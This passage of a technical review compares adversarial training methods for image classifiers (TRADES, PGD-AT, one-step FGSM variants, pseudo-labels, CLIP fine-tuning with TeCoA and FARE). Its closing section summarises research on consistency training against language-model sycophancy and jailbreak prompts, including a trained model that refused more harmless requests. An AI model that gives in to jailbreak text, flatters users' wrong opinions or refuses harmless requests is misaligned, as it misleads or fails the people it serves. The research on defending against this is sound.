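TRADES beats PGD-AT by 5 points under PGD-10 but trails it by more than 6 under AutoAttack. Its accuracy drops 19.1 points between the two attacks, compared with 7.9 for PGD-AT. The TRADES drop is about as large as in Li and colleagues' unstable CIFAR-100 run, but here there is a PGD-AT network for comparison. Running PGD for a thousand steps lowers TRADES's accuracy by only about a third of that drop, so the small number of steps in the training attack can't be the whole problem.

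Among the controlled comparisons, this is the clearest case of TRADES overfitting to its attack much more than PGD-AT does. But it may be a single bad run, since Dong, Xu and colleagues report repeated runs only for CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues' TRADES network on SVHN, which used weight averaging, lost only 3.3 points when they replaced their weaker attack with their stronger one.

### Are one-hot labels too strict?

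Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one class, cause robust overfitting because they are effectively wrong for some adversarial examples. If a blurry picture could be a cat or a dog, a network might reasonably give "cat" 60% on the worst altered version, but training with cross-entropy keeps pushing that probability towards 100%. After the learning rate falls, the network begins to memorise these hard images, and its robustness on new images gets worse.

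They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, for both TRADES and PGD-AT, and small changes are less likely to make an image's label doubtful. The second is that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. The rank correlation between two networks' losses on the training images was 0.85 with the same architecture and 0.78 with different ones. Both findings are consistent with the argument but don't prove it, because a small budget makes the whole task easier, and an image can be hard for every network and still be correctly labelled.

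Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training image over the epochs and penalizes the squared distance between the adversarial output and that average. PGD-AT with this penalty is therefore partly a matching method, with a slowly changing target instead of the current clean output. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised PGD-AT's best AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and its final AutoAttack accuracy by 7.7. PGD-10 accuracy at the best epoch rose by 3.1 points, so most of that improvement also appeared under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

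Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, reduced PGD-AT's loss of AutoAttack accuracy over long training from 5.9 points to 4.6. Temporal ensembling reduced it to about 1 point, so targets that are soft only where the network has been unsure seem to work much better.

The adversarial target in TRADES is the network's output on the clean image, which can stay soft for a difficult image. But the clean term still uses the one-hot label, and as the network fits that label, the adversarial target also becomes closer to one-hot. This would explain why TRADES overfits less than PGD-AT but still overfits.

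On SVHN, adding temporal ensembling to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by 11 points but hardly changed PGD-10 accuracy. Temporal ensembling adds more matching, so matching alone can't have caused PGD to overestimate the original network's robustness.

### Label leaking

Label-based training can also overfit to a specific attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of clean images and images altered by FGSM, a one-step attack. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the attack raised its accuracy.

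They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its one gradient, so its change to the image depends on that label in a simple, repeatable way. The network can learn to infer the label from that change instead of recognising the object. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

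The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which needs no label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on altered ones. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because several steps produce more varied changes. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. They suggested using the network's own prediction instead, or maximising the cross-entropy between its clean and altered outputs, which is the attack TRADES later used.

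Removing the true label from the attack stopped label leaking, but the network still overfit. After training on least-likely-class steps, it had 3.0% accuracy under an iterative version of the same attack, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Under iterative FGSM, its accuracy was slightly lower than the undefended network's, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%.

Not every label-free attack is good for training, either. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM with the predicted class in place of the true label, it scored 40.9% under ordinary FGSM, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training.

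### Catastrophic overfitting

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) reports an even larger gap for FGSM training on CIFAR-10. An FGSM-trained ResNet-18 scored 92.89% on clean images, 96.94% under FGSM and 0% under 20-step PGD.

Robustness from FGSM training appears at first and then disappears. Pan saved a network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network tended to lose robustness first on images where the correct class had the smallest lead, and a second network lost robustness on images in a similar order.

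Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, measured how much the attack raised the loss during training. When FGSM started from the clean image, the attack eventually lowered the loss, because a single step of nearly the full budget overshot the nearby peak. From then on, the network trains on images that are no longer adversarial, so minimizing its loss does not restore the robustness it has lost.

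The network even adapts to the size of the step. *SORA* applies FGSM at other sizes to a network that has collapsed after training at 8/255. Accuracy drops sharply at 2/255 but is unexpectedly high at 6/255, although both changes follow the same direction as the training attack. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet, where networks trained with changes of a fixed size became robust only to changes of that size. They recommended drawing the size at random for each image, and *SORA* likewise varies it for every pixel value.

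Wong and colleagues start the attack from a random point in the box, a method Chen and colleagues call Fast AT. This makes the collapse rarer but doesn't rule it out. In ten runs of Fast AT on CIFAR-10 with the usual step size, the best network kept 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.11% because many runs failed.

### TRADES with a single attack step

TRADES penalises changes in the output near each image, which should make the loss surface smoother and a single large step more reliable. Chen and colleagues therefore expected it to suit one-step training better than PGD-AT does. Their Fast TRADES starts from a random point in the box, takes one step to increase the KL divergence and then applies the TRADES loss. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD, with each method tuned for its best robustness.

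| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ten steps | 51.14% | 28.53% | 21.34% |
| Fast AT, two steps | 49.91% | 27.84% | 20.94% |
| Fast AT, one step | 46.30% | 24.64% | 18.56% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 52.74% | 29.41% | 21.04% |
| Fast TRADES, two steps | 48.78% | 25.47% | 19.26% |
| Fast TRADES, one step | 46.98% | 21.33% | 17.22% |
| Backward smoothing | 52.50% | 30.50% | 22.32% |

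With one-step attacks, TRADES is slightly ahead of the label-based method on CIFAR-10 and behind it on the two harder datasets, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. TRADES also loses more accuracy than the label-based method on all three datasets when training goes from ten steps to one. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.08% to 43.84% for TRADES and from 49.10% to 43.21% for PGD-AT. The best step size was 6/255 for Fast TRADES and 10/255 for the label-based method, although a smoother surface should allow TRADES to use a larger step.

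Either the missing label or the weak first step could be responsible. A KL attack has no gradient at the clean image, and from a random starting point its first step can just as easily go the wrong way. Backward smoothing separates the two explanations, because it changes only the starting point:

1. Add random noise to the clean logits to get a slightly different target output.
2. Take one gradient step from the clean image towards an input that would produce that output.
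3. From there, take one step up the ordinary KL divergence.

Step 2 has a usable gradient at the clean image because its target differs from the clean output. The attack still does not use the label, and the outer loss is still the TRADES loss. Yet robust accuracy rises to 52.50% on CIFAR-10, almost matching ten-step TRADES, and is higher than ten-step TRADES on the other two datasets. Two-step Fast TRADES takes about the same training time but scores 3 to 5 points lower. The gain also holds under AutoAttack, with 51.13% robust accuracy against 48.20% for two-step Fast TRADES.

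So one-step TRADES performs poorly because of its first step. Once the attack has a good starting point, the lack of a label does little harm, though the Fast TRADES results don't suggest that it helps either. It is less clear why the new starting point works so well. Chen and colleagues found that the loss surface curves less at these starting points than at random ones. But in the two-class linear model from the gradient analysis, a random target output would still point half of the attacks in the wrong direction.

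### Adding the label back

The label can also give the first step its direction. In guided adversarial training (GAT), Sriramanan and colleagues use a one-step attack that maximises cross-entropy plus the squared distance between clean and adversarial probabilities. The outer loss includes the same squared distance. To vary the adversarial examples, they leave this term out of the attack in every other iteration.

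On a ResNet-18, GAT had 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.12% for Wong and colleagues' one-step method and 48.75% for ten-step TRADES. Under 20-step PGD, GAT had 53.13% and TRADES 52.39%. GAT's accuracy was therefore 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while TRADES's was 3.6 points lower. This suggests that one-step training with both a label and a matching term may still leave some attack-specific overfitting, though much less than plain FGSM training does.

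Pan's one-step method also combines a label-based attack with a matching loss. With the automatic weight reset to prevent collapse, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four seeds, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the multi-step reference.

One of Pan's failed variants is relevant to whether matching causes overfitting. It matched the adversarial logits to those at the attack's random starting point instead of those at the clean image, and this destroyed the network's robustness. The starting point and the finished adversarial example are one attack step apart, so the penalty measures how much the output changes along the direction of the attack. The network can reduce this penalty by flattening its output in that direction alone. This is harder when matching to the clean image, because the penalty then also covers the change from the random start. TRADES also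 matches to the clean image, so it avoids this particular failure.

### From one step to ten

In Chen and colleagues' two-step runs on CIFAR-10, label-based training comes within 1.2 points of its ten-step result, while TRADES is still 4.0 points short of its own. On CIFAR-100 the gaps are 0.7 and 3.9 points. The KL attack needs more steps to become effective, but at ten steps TRADES is ahead on both datasets. Its one-step weakness is therefore a poor guide to normal training, as long as the extra steps make the attack effective.

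In Li and colleagues' unstable runs, the gradients at successive steps no longer lined up, so a weak starting point probably mattered again, even in standard TRADES. That would fit the finding that a label-based attack removed the instability. Nobody has tried the backward-smoothing start in those runs. If it also removed the instability without using a label, the starting point would be the likely cause.

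## Experiments with other targets: teachers, unlabelled images and pretrained models

TRADES and ALP match the network's output on an adversarial image to a target, its current output on the clean image, so training can lower the penalty by changing either output. If the target comes from a frozen network, training can lower the penalty only by changing the adversarial output.

Let $t$ be the frozen network's output on the clean image. The matching term becomes $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\Vert\,p(x'))$, and its gradient with respect to the adversarial logits is $p(x')-t$. Suppose $t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the network in training gives all three classes a probability of 1/3 on every image. Its clean and adversarial outputs are identical, so the divergence between them is zero, but the divergence from the fixed target is 0.30. In ordinary TRADES, only the clean cross-entropy penalizes this constant, uninformative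 output.

A fixed target does not prevent gradient masking, though, because the matching loss still falls when PGD merely fails to find an adversarial example.

### Teachers and softened targets

Adversarially robust distillation uses a fixed target of this kind. A student network learns to produce the same outputs on adversarial images that a teacher network produces on the clean originals. In principle the teacher does not need to be robust, because it only processes clean images.

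The developer can soften the teacher's outputs by dividing its logits by a number called the temperature. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and a temperature of 2 turns these into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With softer targets, the student stops raising the top class's logit sooner, which keeps its logits small. Experiments with label smoothing have shown that soft targets can inflate accuracy under PGD, so a distilled network needs testing with AutoAttack too.

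In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier version of the same network. Temporal ensembling is similar, but its target is a running average of the network's past predictions. On SVHN, TRADES had much higher AutoAttack accuracy with temporal ensembling than without it. The more slowly changing target may have reduced gradient masking there, or the TRADES run without it may simply have been a bad one.

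### Moving and fixed targets on unlabelled images

Unlabelled images are a useful test because they have no true label to hold the clean output in place. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed those of up to 32,000 others. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 unlabelled images, with a smaller budget of 0.01. They trained on the labelled images with adversarial cross-entropy and tried two targets for the rest:

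- Online targets: the network's current clean output, treated as a constant within each update, with a KL loss.
- Fixed targets: the class that an ordinary classifier, trained beforehand on the labelled images, assigns to the clean image. The loss is cross-entropy to this "pseudo-label".

The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack for the training runs with the most unlabelled images. The figures marked "about" come from adding the reported gains to the baseline.

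| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Virtual adversarial training, one attack step | about 39% | about 81% |
| Online targets | about 45% | about 83% |
| Online and fixed targets together | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| True labels for every image | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Fixed targets alone clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. On SVHN, and with fewer images, the two did about equally well. However, the two kinds of target differ in more than whether they change during training. The fixed targets are one-hot and come from a classifier trained purely for clean accuracy, while the online targets are soft and come from a network that is also learning to be robust.

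The online version also avoids the KL attack. It attacks the class that the network predicts for the clean image, as if that were the true label. This worked better than the KL attack in experiments by Uesato and colleagues, who suspected that the KL attack suffered because its loss is flat at the start and it depends on a lucky starting point. The predicted-class attack needs no true label, so it would be a good one to try in the unstable CIFAR-100 runs, where a label-based attack removed the instability.

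Uesato and colleagues also trained without pseudo-labels while letting the gradient through the clean output. The network learned to predict a uniform distribution on the unlabelled images. Training accuracy was high, but test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. Letting the gradient through the clean output on labelled images did no such harm. They report that they examined this much less carefully than their main results.

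The online term also limited how closely the network fitted the training set. Robust accuracy on training images reached nearly 100% with fixed targets alone but stayed below 80% with online targets. TRADES similarly showed less robust overfitting than PGD-AT in long training.

### How accurate must the fixed target be?

Uesato and colleagues varied the quality of the pseudo-labels by training the first classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%. The final network's robust accuracy hardly changed when the first classifier's error was between 7% and 23%. Even when that error was 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images.

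This group and Carmon's group, discussed below, both analysed a toy model that helps explain the tolerance. Each input is $x=y\mu+\text{noise}$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 and $\mu$ is a fixed direction that separates the classes. A simple learner estimates $\mu$ by averaging $\tilde y x$, where $\tilde y$ is the pseudo-label. If a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is roughly $(1-2e)\mu$ plus noise that shrinks as the number of images grows. At $e=0.23$ the first term is $0.54\mu$, which still points in the right direction. About 3.4 times as many images would restore the original signal-to-noise ratio.

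Better pseudo-labels can still help. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) raised the share of correct pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 from about 73% to between 80% and 90%, and both clean and robust accuracy improved noticeably with TRADES and with PGD-AT. This is compatible with the results of Uesato and colleagues, because an error rate of 27% lies just outside the range where they saw little effect.

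### Pseudo-labels combined with TRADES

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection. They used an ordinary network with 96.0% test accuracy to assign pseudo-labels to the extra images. They then trained a WRN-28-10 on both sets with the TRADES loss and β = 6, using the pseudo-label as $y$ for the extra images. The pseudo-label therefore enters only the clean cross-entropy, and the WRN-28-10's adversarial output is still trained to match its own clean output.

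The comparison used only the matching term on the extra images, without pseudo-labels. The last column below shows the accuracy lost to a PGD attack tuned against the pseudo-label network.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with early stopping, no extra images | 84.5% | 54.1% | 30.4 points |
| Extra images, self-matching only | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7 points |
| Extra images, pseudo-labels and self-matching | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2 points |

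Fixed pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy by 6.0 points, mainly by improving classification. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points, which accounts for the whole gain, so the predictions did not become more stable under attack. Self-matching on the extra images had already reduced the drop in accuracy under attack, but it slightly lowered clean accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A network in robust training never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own outputs are poor training targets, while the frozen network's outputs are accurate from the start. True labels would add little more. On SVHN, using true labels instead of pseudo-labels for 531,000 extra images raised robust accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Without those images, it was 75.3%.

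Their self-matching run did not collapse to uniform predictions, even though it let the gradient flow through the clean output. On a smaller network, treating that output as a constant made no difference to the final performance. The results most likely differ from those of Uesato and colleagues because of the number of labels, 50,000 against 4,000. Carmon and colleagues had also worried about a collapse and tried an extra term to discourage uniform predictions, but it only made the network worse. At a weight of 0.6, it cut the smaller network's robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%.

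### Did these gains survive stronger attacks?

Uesato and colleagues tested their large networks with the MultiTargeted attack. The combined method below used the full CIFAR-10 training set and 200,000 unlabelled web images.

| Training | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, released network | 47.04% | 44.54% | 2.5 points |
| PGD-AT, retrained | 52.93% | 47.10% | 5.8 points |
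| TRADES, released network | 57.11% | 52.58% | 4.5 points |
| Online and fixed targets together | 62.18% | 53.35% | 8.8 points |

The combined method's lead over TRADES shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.8. This looks like attack-specific overfitting, but the targets may not be the cause. Uesato and colleagues used a margin-loss attack to train both the combined method and their retrained PGD-AT network. That PGD-AT network also has a larger drop than the released one. In Gowal and colleagues' later grid, PGD-AT with a margin attack had the largest drop. The remaining three-point difference between the two retrained networks could come from the matching term, the fixed targets or the extra images.

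Further checks on the largest network, with 106 layers, showed little sign of masked gradients. The gradient-free SPSA attack left accuracy at 64.9%, while 200-step PGD with 20 restarts reduced it to 61.1%. The MultiTargeted attack reduced it further, to 56.3%. On a few images where MultiTargeted succeeded and PGD failed, PGD's final loss depended on the random start, which Uesato and colleagues accept as evidence of some masking.

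Carmon and colleagues relied on gradient-based attacks for the 62.5% network, and using 20 restarts instead of five lowered its accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Their second experiment, which trained networks with random noise instead of attacks, gives better evidence. They tested these networks with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. This method can certify that no change up to a given Euclidean size alters the prediction. Pseudo-labels again beat self-matching. Masked gradients can't inflate a certificate, so they can't be the general reason that fixed targets do better.

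### Fine-tuning CLIP with labels or with a frozen copy

For a pretrained model, a natural fixed target is the model as it was before fine-tuning. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest in angle to the image's. CLIP can therefore classify images from datasets it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification, but it has almost no robustness to small adversarial changes in the image.

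TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, is the label-based remedy. It treats the cosines between the image embedding and the class captions as logits and applies PGD-AT to them, changing only the image encoder. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced, uses neither labels nor captions. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the frozen original, its loss is

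$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The allowed set includes the clean image, so a small loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original, and FARE needs no separate clean term. The two encoders are identical at the start of fine-tuning, so this loss, like KL, has zero gradient at the clean image.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an image's cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most $2/\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert$ times the distance between the original and new image embeddings. For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. The bound also applies to adversarial embeddings and to captions for classes that fine-tuning never used.

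Both methods used two epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255. The zero-shot columns show averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
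| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is far more robust than FARE on ImageNet, where it trained with the labels. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy. For the encoders trained at 4/255, clean accuracy on Cars, a dataset of car models, is 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA.

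FARE's advantage in zero-shot robustness is smaller and depends on the perturbation budget. Its 0.5-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders score 50% without an attack, which is chance level. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. The attack also lowers FARE's accuracy by 28.7 points, compared with 22.3 for TeCoA. As with Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labels, the fixed target mostly preserves good clean predictions.

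CLIP's encoder also supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. LLaVA uses both the direction and the length of an embedding, but TeCoA constrains only the direction. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's average score on clean images over four captioning and question-answering datasets was 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA.

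For the classification results, Schlarmann and colleagues used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and left out Square, so gradient masking remains possible. Their transfer test is mildly reassuring. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA's captioning score was 108.8 on images made to fool a different model with the original encoder, and 40.9 under direct attack. Badly masked gradients would have weakened the direct attack, though images made on an undefended model are a weak test of a robust one.

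### Is the missing label what helps?

Unlike TeCoA, FARE uses no labels and anchors the fine-tuned model to the original. PMG-AFT partly separates these two differences, because it keeps TeCoA's label-based approach but, as *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes, uses the original CLIP to regularise fine-tuning. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the three methods after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Of its 11 clean-accuracy results, FARE beats TeCoA in ten, while PMG-AFT beats TeCoA in all 11 and falls between TeCoA and FARE in eight. An anchor therefore recovers part of the lost clean accuracy even when training still uses labels.

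Richer text also helps. The method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses it to guide fine-tuning and beats FARE in seven of those 11 results. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that TeCoA trains against one fixed list of class names and distorts everything else, and this result supports part of that argument. The problem may be more that TeCoA's labels are narrow than that it uses labels.

A label-based attack on CLIP can also be too narrow. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made with plain cosine similarity may fail when similarity is measured with richer descriptions, and that this makes encoders trained on them less robust. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA's text guidance and FARE's image matching in one framework, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) focuses on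 the text encoder, which both methods leave unchanged.

### Consistency training in language models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied a similar idea to prompts. They paired a clean prompt with a "wrapped" version containing a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusals. The model answered the clean prompt once, before training, and then learned to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Because this target is fixed, the method resembles distillation from a frozen copy more than it resembles TRADES. For comparison, they also trained on fixed answers from older models.

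Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own answers raised the rate at which it resisted wrong suggestions from 86.0% to 89.2%, while training it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered the rate to 81.4%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with its own answers and to 66.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The jailbreak results were mixed. Attacks from one test set succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.9% of the time after training on its own answers and 11.2% after training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the model trained on its own answers also refused more harmless requests. For the small Gemma 3 4B, training on an older model's answers worked better, with attacks succeeding 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% after training on its own.

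Irpan and colleagues trained only on prompts where the model refused the clean request, which avoids training it to match a bad answer. Their training wrappers came from a prepared set rather than a search against the current model, so there was no inner maximisation that gradient masking could defeat. The model could still overfit to the wrappers. The test included some unseen jailbreaks, but no attacker who kept rewriting the prompt in response to the trained model's answers.
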